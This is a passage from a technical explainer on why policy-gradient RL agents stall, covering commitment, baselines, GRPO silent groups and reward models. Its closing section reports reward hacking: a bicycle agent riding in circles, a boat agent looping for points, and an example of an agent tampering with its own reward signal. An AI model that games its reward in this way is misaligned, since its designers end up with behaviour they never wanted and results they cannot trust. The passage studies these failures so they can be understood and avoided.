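| 5 | 0.994 | 0.413 | −6.20 |

The third column hardly changes after the first few pulls. It approaches about 0.41, which is the chance that the agent picks the worse arm forever. This limit is an infinite product, and a product of this kind stays above zero when the chances of breaking the run on each pull add up to a finite total. Here those chances are 0.5, 0.119, 0.042, 0.015 and so on. Each is soon little more than a third of the one before, so the total is finite.

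An agent that starts on the better arm can still fail. One pull of that arm takes θ to 4 and p to 0.98. If the next pull lands on the worse arm, which happens about once in 56 times, dividing by 1 − p makes θ drop by nearly 56, to about −52. Including these cases, the overall chance of failure is roughly 0.42.

An unbiased estimate guarantees very little about any one training run. The expected change in θ is still 1 per pull at every value of p, so the mean of θ across agents rises steadily even though about 42% of them head for minus infinity. Rare but very large corrections keep the mean rising. An agent at θ = −4.18 would jump by about 133 if it pulled the better arm, but it has only a 1.5% chance of doing so, and that chance shrinks each time it pulls the worse one.

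In Chung and colleagues' simulations with the same baseline, the share of runs that ended on the worse arm rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size grew. A baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this. With b = 0.5, pulling the worse arm raises θ by 0.5/(1 − p) and pulling the better arm raises it by 0.5/p, so every update favours the better arm.

The two-armed case alone can't show whether commitment or noise is to blame, because the variance of the natural gradient estimate also grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Chung and colleagues separate the two by comparing baselines with equal variance, and by using a three-armed bandit in which the minimum-variance baseline can fail. They also show that breaking the loop is enough. If the agent draws its actions from a separate policy that gives every arm a large enough chance, and corrects for this with importance sampling, the natural gradient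 finds the best arm with any bounded baseline. For example, an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time pulls each of two arms at least 5% of the time, so its chance of missing the better arm for 100 pulls is at most 0.6%.

### Why the ordinary softmax gradient recovers

The ordinary gradient doesn't divide by the probability. In the same bandit, with the same baseline of −1, each pull of the worse arm lowers θ by p, the probability of the better arm. As the worse arm becomes more likely, p shrinks, and so does the step. Over four such pulls, the chance of pulling the worse arm rises from 0.5 to 0.62, 0.71, 0.76 and 0.80, the same sequence as in the constant-reward example.

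After t straight pulls of the worse arm, the chance that the next pull breaks the run is close to 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the chance that the run never ends is zero. The chance that the first ten pulls all land on the worse arm is about 7%, and for the first 1,000 it is about 0.06%. The factor that makes the softmax gradient slow to leave a bad policy also keeps it from committing fully to one.

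This holds beyond two arms and with noisy rewards. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that the updates keep any action's probability from falling faster than 1/t, so the agent samples every action infinitely often. That proof needs a small step size, but *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that the method converges to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant step size, as long as no two arms have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies that compute preferences from features of the actions, under conditions on those features.

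None of these theorems guarantees convergence by a particular time. In the simulations of *Small steps no more*, three of ten runs at the largest step size were still far from the best reward after a million steps. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, uses a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm to explain one way this can happen. The example is a bandit with two good arms, separated by a small gap Δ, and a moderately large number of much worse arms. The bad arms quickly lose probability to the two good ones, but the good arms don't gain equally. Unless the step size is very small, the process "picks a winner" between them at random before it has had time to tell them apart. The agent is then left with a two-armed problem, possibly with nearly all its probability on the worse of the two.

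With only two arms, a step size a little below Δ is enough to avoid this. In Lattimore's construction, it has to be of the order of Δ², or the agent goes on losing reward at a constant rate for a very long time. For a gap of 0.01, that means a step size of about 0.0001 instead of a little below 0.01. A second paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves that sufficiently small steps also work in the standard step-by-step setting, though Lattimore calls the required size "disappointing". For a reward designer, narrow gaps between good options are a problem even when the reward is positive, bounded and correct on average. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't help unless the step size falls too, because it enlarges the early random moves along with the gap.

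### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turn the idea of commitment into a number. They separate sampling from updating by asking what the update rule would do if the agent sampled one action a at every step. The committal rate is then

κ(a) = sup { α ≥ 0 : t^α · (1 − π_t(a)) stays bounded as t grows },

where π_t(a) is the action's probability after t such updates. A rate of 1 means that the probability of doing anything else falls like 1/t, and a rate of 2 means it falls like 1/t². If it falls exponentially, the rate is infinite. A rule that never lets the action's probability approach 1 has a rate of 0.

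The critical value is 1 because, as in the two bandit examples, the sum of 1/t^α is finite when α is above 1, and an unlucky run can then last forever. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that a method is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. They compare three methods on bandits with positive, noise-free rewards. The third, geometry-aware normalised policy gradient (GNPG), divides the gradient by its length so that the agent doesn't slow down where the gradient is small.

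| Method | With the exact gradient | With sampled actions | Committal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax policy gradient | Gap to the best reward shrinks like 1/t | Converges to the best policy | 1 |
| Natural policy gradient | Gap shrinks exponentially | Can fail | Infinite |
| GNPG | Gap shrinks exponentially | Can fail | Infinite |

The ranking of the methods reverses between the second column and the third. In the bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, with exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, the natural gradient takes 46 updates to raise p from 0.01 to 0.5, while the softmax gradient takes about 1,080. With sampled actions and a positive offset, the natural gradient's large updates leave some agents stuck on the wrong arm.

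Mei, Dai and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unavoidable for a broad class of methods. To approach the best policy at a rate of 1/t^α, a method needs a committal rate of at least α on the best action. But an agent that doesn't yet know which action is best will normally commit just as fast to some worse one. If α is above 1, that worse action can trap it. Such a method can be certain of reaching the best policy, or it can have a chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. (The theorem also assumes that a run of nothing but the best action leaves that action at least as likely as any other history of the same length would.)

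Outside information makes it possible to avoid the trade-off between speed and certainty. If the baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, the natural gradient raises the best action's probability whenever the agent samples it and lowers the probability of any other action the agent samples. The committal rate is then infinite for the best action and 0 for the rest, and the method is both fast and certain to converge to the best action. However, choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what reward the best action gives.

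A low committal rate doesn't guarantee success either. An update rule that never changes the policy has a rate of 0 and learns nothing. If the designer subtracts a baseline larger than the best reward, the natural gradient lowers the probability of every action the agent samples, so the policy avoids committing early but never settles.

Mei, Dai and colleagues also use the theory to explain why practical methods such as PPO give very different results with different random seeds, and why running several copies and keeping the best works. If one run of the natural-gradient agent above fails 42% of the time, ten independent runs will all fail about once in 5,500 attempts. The explanation of random seeds is plausible but loose, because it treats PPO as a kind of natural gradient. PPO also normally subtracts a learned value from the return, which the failing algorithms in the table do not.

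### Value baselines as a brake

Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, prove that subtracting the true value V from the reward lowers the natural gradient's committal rate from infinity to 1. The method then reaches the best policy with probability 1, and the gap to the best reward shrinks like 1/t.

The value baseline slows commitment to an arm because the value moves with the policy. For example, an agent might choose among three arms that pay 1, 0.7 and 0, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. Without a baseline, each pull of the middle arm at these probabilities raises its preference by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, at a step size of 1. The policy's value is 0.64, so with the value baseline the same pull adds only 0.06/0.9, or 0.067. As the middle arm approaches certainty, the value approaches 0.7 and the increase approaches zero. The arm's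 preference then grows like the logarithm of the number of pulls, whereas without a baseline it grows in proportion to that number.

Once the third arm's probability falls below three-sevenths of the first arm's, the value exceeds the middle arm's reward of 0.7, and every pull of the middle arm makes that arm less likely to be chosen again. Mei, Chung and colleagues describe a "vicious circle", in which bad luck in sampling and aggressive updates reinforce each other. They also describe a "virtuous circle", in which gentle updates keep the samples varied enough for the agent to find a better action and correct itself.

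They conclude that the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive, not by reducing variance, since the variance of the natural gradient estimate is unbounded with or without it. The argument is strong for noise-free rewards, because the proof allows any constant step size. It is weaker for noisy rewards, because the proof multiplies each step by the probability of the sampled action. This cancels the division that made the variance unbounded, so the agent's steps have bounded variance even though the estimate does not. The required step size also depends on the true average rewards, which a real agent doesn't know.

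Escape can also be very slow. In one simulation with 20 actions, the best action had a mean reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95, and each observed reward was 3 points above or below its mean. The agent started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action. Its reward stayed near 0.95 for about eight million updates before it found the best action, so a run stopped after five million would have looked stuck.

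In practice the agent has to learn the value function it uses as a baseline, and the learned values usually start near zero. If all rewards are positive, the early advantages are positive too, and the agent trains for a while as though it had no baseline. Centring the rewards, or training the critic before updating the policy, would shorten that period.

### The wedding and the party

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, make the more basic objection that one kind of rewarded event can keep strengthening an action without limit. In mode collapse, a policy puts nearly all its probability on one output. Their example is a language model that completes the phrase "We had a" with "wedding", which earns 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The agent's estimate of the situation's value starts at 0 and then equals the last reward it received. The agent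 adds each advantage directly to its preference for the word it chose.

| Episode | Word | Advantage | Chance of "wedding" afterwards | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | party | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 3 | party | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 4 | wedding | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 |

Every switch from "wedding" to "party" and back adds another 1 to the gap between the two preferences, so the chance of "wedding" approaches 1. The agent learns what both words earn in its first two episodes but keeps updating. Turner and Einhorn accept that "wedding" is the best answer under this reward. They object that a designer may want reward to provide a limited amount of feedback, and that the process discourages exploration. Suppose a party at one particular restaurant would earn 2. While the estimated value is 1, every ordinary "party" has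 a negative advantage, so the agent may stop saying "party" before it reaches the ending that earns 2.

The restaurant case is fully an example of early commitment, but the basic example is not. If the agent in the table said "wedding" every time, its advantage would be zero from the second episode on and its policy would stop changing, so its committal rate is 0. If both words had a reward of 1, the probability of the first word sampled would rise to 0.73 and stay there. "Wedding" keeps becoming more likely because its reward is higher, but it does so more and more slowly, because each further increase requires the agent to sample "party", which becomes increasingly rare.

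Turner and Einhorn propose replacing the value in the advantage with the agent's prediction for the particular action it took:

A*(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)] − Q(s, a).

They call this the action-conditioned TD error, or ACTDE. In the example, the first "wedding" gets an advantage of 1 and the first "party" gets 0.5. After that, both predictions are right, so all updates are zero. The chance of "wedding" settles at e/(e + e^0.5), about 0.62. In general, each action's preference rises by a total of exactly that action's reward.

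A baseline that depends on the action biases the gradient, here deliberately. The agent no longer maximises expected reward, and the scale of the rewards now affects how strongly the final policy favours the better option. With rewards of 10 and 11, the better option gets 73% of the probability. Multiplying both rewards by ten raises this to more than 99.99%, whereas adding the same amount to every action's reward doesn't change the final policy. Turner and Einhorn also consider an agent that starts with a 99% chance of tampering with its own reward signal for 100 points and a 1% chance of eating pizza for 10. They put the final chance of pizza at 0.02%, but their own formula gives less than 10⁻⁴¹. Although the amount of reinforcement is finite, a large enough reward still collapses the policy in practice.

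Einhorn tested the idea on a small transformer that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Under the payoffs he used, the best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. PPO learned to alternate straight away. With ACTDE, the model at first alternated with high probability, then drifted towards a mixed strategy over 10,000 rounds of training, and the results varied between trials. Turner and Einhorn suspected that it was moving towards an even split regardless of reward, and so losing what it had learned. The outcome also depended on implementation details such as whether the code normalised the advantages. ACTDE did avoid collapse, but the collapsed policy was the best one for this task. A planned comparison on text adventure games failed because the language models never learned to play.

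Commenters on the post thought Turner had blamed the wrong part of the algorithm. One wrote that the advantage formula is sound and that the swings in value come from estimating it with a learning rate of 1. Another attributed the problem to exploration in general, because an agent that updates only on what it has seen needs some way to keep trying every action, such as an entropy bonus or a measure of its own uncertainty. Turner replied that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate, so the swings did cause the collapse in his example.

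The critics are right on this narrow point. If the agent has the exact value at every step, then when the chance of "wedding" is 0.73, the value is 0.865 and the advantages are about +0.135 for "wedding" and −0.365 for "party". Both advantages make "wedding" more likely, so the policy still tends to certainty, even without any swings. Better exploration would help with the restaurant, because the agent would eventually find the ending worth 2, but the agent would still settle on a single answer afterwards because it maximises expected reward. Whether that is a fault depends on the task, since, as one reader pointed out, there are actions, such as murder, that an agent shouldn't keep even slightly probable for the sake of variety.

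The usual way to keep a language model's answers varied is to penalise its KL divergence from the starting model. Another reader described this penalty mainly as a limit on large jumps, with variety as a side effect. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives a reason not to rely on it, since with a weak penalty and equal rewards, the policy that maximises the objective can itself be collapsed. In the standard form of the penalty, with strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Two equally rewarded answers keep their starting ratio, so if the original model preferred one by 100 to 1, the trained model should too. With β = 0.01, a reward difference of only 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by about 22,000.

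## The view that too little difference in reward is the problem

An agent can also stop learning because nothing it tries makes a difference to its reward. If a language model answers a hard question in a thousand different ways, all of them wrong, and earns zero every time, its rewards provide no evidence that any answer is better than another. Its gradient estimates are all zero, so it is stuck even though the estimates have no noise and it hasn't committed to any one answer. According to the third explanation, many stuck agents are in this position or close to it. The outputs they are likely to produce earn nearly the same reward, so the policy gradient is close to zero, however poor that reward is.

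### Why equal rewards leave no gradient

Subtracting the policy's average reward V leaves the expected gradient unchanged. With g again standing for ∇ log π,

∇J = E[(R − V) g].

If every likely output earns about V, then R − V is close to zero for all of them and the average is too. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality makes this precise. It limits the average of a product to the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes:

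|∇J| ≤ √E[(R − V)²] · √E[|g|²].

The first factor is the standard deviation of the reward, and the second measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Neither depends on the average reward, so the gradient is zero whether an agent's outputs all earn 0.1 or all earn 0.9.

In the two-armed bandit, the factors are √(p(1 − p)) · Δ and √(p(1 − p)). Their product is p(1 − p)Δ, the exact gradient. It can be small because the arms give nearly the same reward or because the agent almost never pulls one of them. Early commitment causes the second condition, so the two explanations overlap. They differ when the policy is still random. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over a million wrong answers has a high entropy of 13.8 nats but no reward spread, and it cannot be made more random.

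### The theorem for language models

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound of this kind for models that choose each token with a softmax. For a prompt x and rewards between −1 and 1,

|∇V(x)| ≤ 6 · L · K · SD(x)^(2/3).

- V(x) is the model's expected reward on the prompt.
- L is the length of the output in tokens.
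- K is the most that the network's token preferences can change per unit of change in its parameters, at any position in any output.
- SD(x) is the standard deviation of reward across the model's outputs for that prompt.

Because the ceiling scales with the 2/3 power of the standard deviation, cutting the standard deviation from 1 to 0.001 lowers the ceiling by a factor of only 100. This weakness comes from the proof, not the gradient. The gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up, and the Cauchy-Schwarz argument then gives a lower ceiling of √L · K · SD(x). For a given length L and K, the true gradient must therefore shrink at least in proportion to the standard deviation.

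The theorem bounds each prompt's gradient separately, so optimisers such as Adam don't solve the problem. They rescale the gradient of a whole batch, which makes the update larger but doesn't restore the share of a prompt whose own gradient is near zero. The same bound applies to PPO's gradient at the start of each round of updates, when the old and new policies are identical, and loosens only as the policies diverge.

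Supervised training on correct answers can produce a large gradient even when the model rarely gives those answers. If the better of two arms has a probability of 0.001 and a reward gap of 1, the policy gradient is about 0.001, because the agent rarely samples that arm. A supervised update that raises the arm's probability has a gradient of 0.999. Razin and colleagues expect small policy gradients to be a problem mainly when developers want to reverse something the model already does, or when the task's text is unlike the model's pretraining text. In their experiments, a short supervised stage before reinforcement learning was the most promising remedy.

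### Rewards at the end of a long task

A reward that arrives only after a long series of correct decisions also varies very little between episodes. Suppose an agent has to make 20 binary choices, earns 1 if they are all correct and 0 otherwise, and starts by choosing at random. It succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. After a million episodes, there is still a 39% chance that it has never succeeded and so has learned nothing.

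More samples would make the agent's estimates more accurate, but the gradient itself is tiny. If each choice has its own sigmoid policy, the gradient for each parameter is the success rate times the chance of getting that choice wrong, or about 0.0000005. With a step size of 0.1, an agent following the exact gradient would need about 1.1 million updates to double its success rate and 2.4 million to reach 50%. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality guarantees a small gradient when the reward's spread is small, but the gradient can be far smaller than this bound. Here the reward's standard deviation is about 0.001, which limits the full gradient's length to about 0.002, and the actual length is about 0.000002.

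*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal et al., 2019) shows that when rewards are sparse, the gradient can shrink exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps in the task. Its example is a chain of H + 2 states in which only one action in the last state is rewarded. The parameters in this example are the action probabilities themselves, so the softmax does not cause the shrinkage.

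The same paper proves that, for policies of this kind, a point where the gradient is exactly zero is close to optimal as long as training starts from a wide enough range of states. An agent at the beginning of a long chain is therefore on an almost flat slope, not at a poor local optimum. The theorem also suggests starting some episodes partway through the task, if the designer can. In the 20-choice example, an agent that starts with 19 correct choices made succeeds half the time. If episodes start equally often at each of the 20 choices, the average success rate is about 5%. This restores the spread in reward without changing the reward, whereas partial credit changes it.

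### Accurate reward models that train slowly

When developers have no exact test of an answer's quality, they often train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that accuracy is not enough, because it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

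For example, suppose a policy gives three answers with equal probability, and their true qualities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A narrow reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, ranking every pair correctly. A wide one scores them 0, 0.8 and 0.7, ranking the last two in the wrong order. If the policy has a separate preference for each answer, average true quality at first rises about 33 times as fast under the wide model. With enough training, however, the policy trained on the wide model settles on the answer with quality 0.5, slightly below its starting average of 0.53.

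Multiplying the narrow model's scores by 40 would fix its slow start, so comparisons between reward models only make sense on a common scale. Even on a common scale, rewards can differ too little if most of a reward model's range covers answers the policy almost never gives. For example, a reward model can score gibberish far below everything else and still give nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy produces.

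Razin and colleagues prove three results for an agent that follows exact gradients in very small steps:

- **Low variance means slow improvement.** The time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The 2023 theorem could not show this on its own, because a gradient that starts small might grow quickly. The new proof shows that low variance also limits how fast it can grow.
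- **Accuracy doesn't determine speed.** For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which true reward rises as slowly as one likes, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises fast. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others. The time it needs is at most proportional to one over that answer's starting probability.
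- **The best reward model depends on the policy.** Suppose model A gives a high score only to answer a, and model B only to answer b. A policy that sometimes gives a but almost never b will learn quickly from A and slowly from B. For a policy with the opposite habits, the order reverses, even if both policies start with the same average true reward.

The results on accuracy and on different policies assume a separate parameter for every possible answer, which real language models don't have. They also show only that, at almost any level of accuracy, there exist some reward models that train a policy quickly and others that train it slowly. Accuracy matters more when no gradient is involved. If a developer samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, only the ranking counts, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

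The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. A published reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgement. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on answer pairs taken in different proportions from Pythia and an existing dataset. They made a sixth by bringing the true rewards closer together without changing their order, and then put all the rewards on a common scale.

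| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

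The squeezed reward was perfectly accurate but raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on Pythia's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in true reward. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with that gain, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and one of them was designed to be accurate but raise true reward slowly, which helps explain the negative correlation.

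In the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model raised true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, though, the gains from learned models levelled off sooner and could reverse, as in the three-answer example.

A second set of experiments paired several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four public reward models, and the best reward model varied from one language model to another. RM-Gemma-2B scored lowest of the four on a standard accuracy benchmark but had the highest reward variance for every language model. High variance lets a policy change quickly, and training with RM-Gemma-2B produced the largest gains in the score it assigned. Those gains didn't carry over to true reward, because the reward model's accuracy determines whether the policy changes in a useful direction.

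### Silent groups in GRPO

With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO turns low spread into no signal at all. A group whose answers all pass or all fail is silent, meaning that every advantage is zero. If each answer succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of eight is silent is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate p | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
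| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a success rate of 95% gives the same result as 5%, though silence does less harm there.

Silent groups are common in practice. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard GRPO run on mathematics problems, with groups of eight, in which they appeared in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. If success rates had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula would give an average of 22%, which means many prompts must have been very hard or very easy for the model. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 20% of prompts gave a signal when training models to call external software.

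These figures show wasted computation, but they don't prove that silent groups themselves hold learning back. Without division by the standard deviation, GRPO's average update over all groups of eight, including silent ones, is exactly 7/8 of the true gradient. The factor is 7/8 because each answer's own reward is part of its baseline. The occasional mixed group makes up for the silent ones. When a prompt is hard, silent groups are mostly a symptom of an already small gradient.

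### Dividing by the standard deviation

Most versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.331. The successful answer's advantage is 0.875/0.331, or 2.65, and each failed answer's is −0.125/0.331, or −0.38.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Without division: correct, wrong | With division: correct, wrong |
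|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875, −0.125 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 |
| 7 | +0.125, −0.875 | +0.38, −2.65 |

Division cancels the reward's scale and also gives rare successes more influence. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) further amplifies the advantages of rare correct answers on hard prompts. Mishra and colleagues point out that without division, training concentrates on the prompts with the largest reward spread. With pass-or-fail rewards, those are the prompts the model solves about half the time.

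One objection is that division changes what the agent maximises. With large groups and pass-or-fail rewards, it turns the gradient of the success rate p into ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Under this objective, raising the success rate on one prompt from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising another from 50% to 51%, and so does going from 98% to 99%. A designer might want the extra weight on hard prompts, but few would choose it for prompts the model has nearly solved. On those nearly solved prompts, a lone failure gets an advantage of −2.65. If that failure is really a correct answer that the grader marked wrong, the error produces one of the largest updates in the batch.

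With graded rewards, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges real and random differences alike, as batch normalisation does. If seven answers score 0.500 and one scores 0.501, their advantages are again −0.38 and 2.65, unless the software adds a constant to the standard deviation to prevent this. Enlarging the difference is useful only if it is real, as with the squeezed reward in the Pythia experiment.

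Dividing by the standard deviation also helps hard prompts less than the table suggests, because a group whose rewards are all equal still produces no update. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, division multiplies the expected update by 3.0 at a success rate of 1% and by 2.1 at 50%, so hard prompts gain only about 1.4 times as much as evenly balanced ones. With very large groups, the multipliers are 10 and 2, a fivefold difference. The case for dividing is strongest when groups are large and grading is reliable.

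### Remedies for silent groups

Some remedies use less computation on groups whose answers all get the same reward, while others try to get a signal from them. The simplest remedy, dynamic sampling from *DAPO* (2025), discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples new prompts until the batch is full.

In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) generate a few answers to each prompt before deciding whether to generate the rest. They drop prompts with a success rate above 75% on these first answers and postpone those below 12.5%. Liu and colleagues skip prompts that the model fully solved in the previous one or two passes through the data. They also compute updates from only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group, because in their setting updates took three to five times as much computation as generating answers.

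In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) deliberately create differences in reward. They first train a model on successful and failed attempts, each labelled "high reward" or "low reward". During reinforcement learning, they put a randomly chosen label in front of each attempt, so that a group should contain both good and bad attempts. When the model is in use, it always gets the "high reward" label.

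Yu and colleagues instead give each token its own advantage, based on how uncertain the model was at that point and how far the token's probability has moved from the starting model's. When every response in a group gets the same reward, that reward determines whether training encourages or discourages those movements, so the update isn't zero.

| Source | Test | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 mathematics competition | Score rose from 42 to 50 |
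| Kim and colleagues | Four Qwen models, mathematics | 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer answers than GRPO with 64 or 128 per prompt; 1.0 to 1.4 times fewer with 16 |
| Liu and colleagues | Two Qwen models, tool calling | Same performance 1.7 and 2.6 times faster |
| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, tool calling over several turns | Accuracy rose from 48.75% to 85% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, five mathematics tests | Average rose from 18.1% to 22.9% and from 27.1% to 30.3% |

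Dynamic sampling produced the eight-point gain in *DAPO* as the last of several changes to a system that had started at 30 points. The gain might have been larger or smaller if the changes had been made in a different order. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports the opposite effect. Accuracy peaked around step 75, and dynamic sampling then held back further improvement. The paper suggests that filtering may remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only bad ones. That doesn't fit the published method, which discards whole groups and keeps only those with at least one correct and one wrong answer.

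*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling discards hard prompts and so trains the model on a narrow range of medium difficulty. Discarding them loses no signal, because ordinary GRPO also learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. But replacing a hard prompt with an easier one doesn't help the model solve the hard one, so *Reinforce-Ada* generates more answers for hard prompts instead. At a success rate of 1%, going from 8 answers to 64 cuts the chance that all answers get the same reward from 92% to 53%, but takes eight times the compute. Liu and colleagues note that this approach needs fewer training steps but makes each one slower.

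In Kim and colleagues' test with a 14-billion-parameter model, dynamic sampling generated more answers than GRPO but took less time, because it needed 200 steps instead of 500. It generated 4.92 million answers before reaching the target accuracy, against 4.10 million for GRPO and 2.15 million for Kim and colleagues' own method. Multiplying the number of steps by their average duration gives about 25 hours for dynamic sampling, 34 for GRPO and 15 for Kim and colleagues' method. On tool calling, Liu and colleagues found that dynamic sampling made training significantly longer.

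Zhong and colleagues report the largest gain, but most of it came from the first stage, in which the model trained on labelled attempts. After that stage, ordinary GRPO reached 73.75%, and adding labels during reinforcement learning raised this to 85%. When the first stage used only successful attempts, adding labels during reinforcement learning lowered accuracy from 48.75% to 46.25%. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding them after a first stage with labelled attempts raised accuracy by 2.5 points. Every overall score is a multiple of 1.25 points, which suggests a test of about 80 tasks, so 2.5 points would be two tasks.

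Zhong and colleagues prove that labels guarantee reward spread within a group, but this spread need not produce a useful gradient. Suppose every attempt labelled "high reward" succeeds and every one labelled "low reward" fails. The advantages are no longer zero, but they depend only on the label, not on what the model did after reading it. They act like a constant offset for each label, so the expected gradient is still zero. The model can learn only from differences between attempts with the same label. Consistent with this, the training logs show that the gap between the largest and smallest advantage in a group averaged 3.51 in the run that scored 46.25% and 3.46 in the one that scored 73.75%.

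It is also unclear how much of Yu and colleagues' gain comes from silent groups, because their method changes the advantages in mixed groups too, and they trained with a single random seed. To try to rule out more sampling as the cause, they raised the group size from 8 to 10, and the smaller model's average rose only to 19.1%. But at a success rate of 5%, two extra answers reduce the chance of a silent group only from 66% to 60%, so groups of 64 would have been a much stronger test.

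## The view that the reward pays for the wrong behaviour

Giving good and bad outputs different rewards helps only if the good outputs get the higher reward. According to the fourth explanation, many agents that look stuck have no learning problem. They repeat a loop or end the episode early because no other behaviour would earn more under the reward the designer wrote.

Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping kinds. Sometimes the scoring rule favours behaviour the designer didn't want, and the designer has to change the reward. In other cases the rule is reasonable, but a bug in the environment lets the agent skip the task, so the designer repairs the environment instead.

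### A bicycle, a football and a boat

The best-known early case is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

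Klassen's (2016) lecture on reward shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short track. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a forward step gives 2 and a backward step still gives −1. A step forward and a step back therefore give 1 in total. With no time limit and no discounting, an agent that keeps repeating these two steps eventually collects more than the goal is worth.

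*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) retells a similar soccer example that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) made well known. An agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it, leave it and touch it again instead of trying to win.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but players score points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. Even so, it scored more than it could have by finishing the race normally, and on average 20% more than human players.

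The bicycle agent learned with Sarsa, which estimates the value of each action and doesn't use policy gradients. The example still applies to policy gradients, because if circling earns the highest return, it is the best policy for any algorithm that maximises return.

### When a loop or a pit is the best choice

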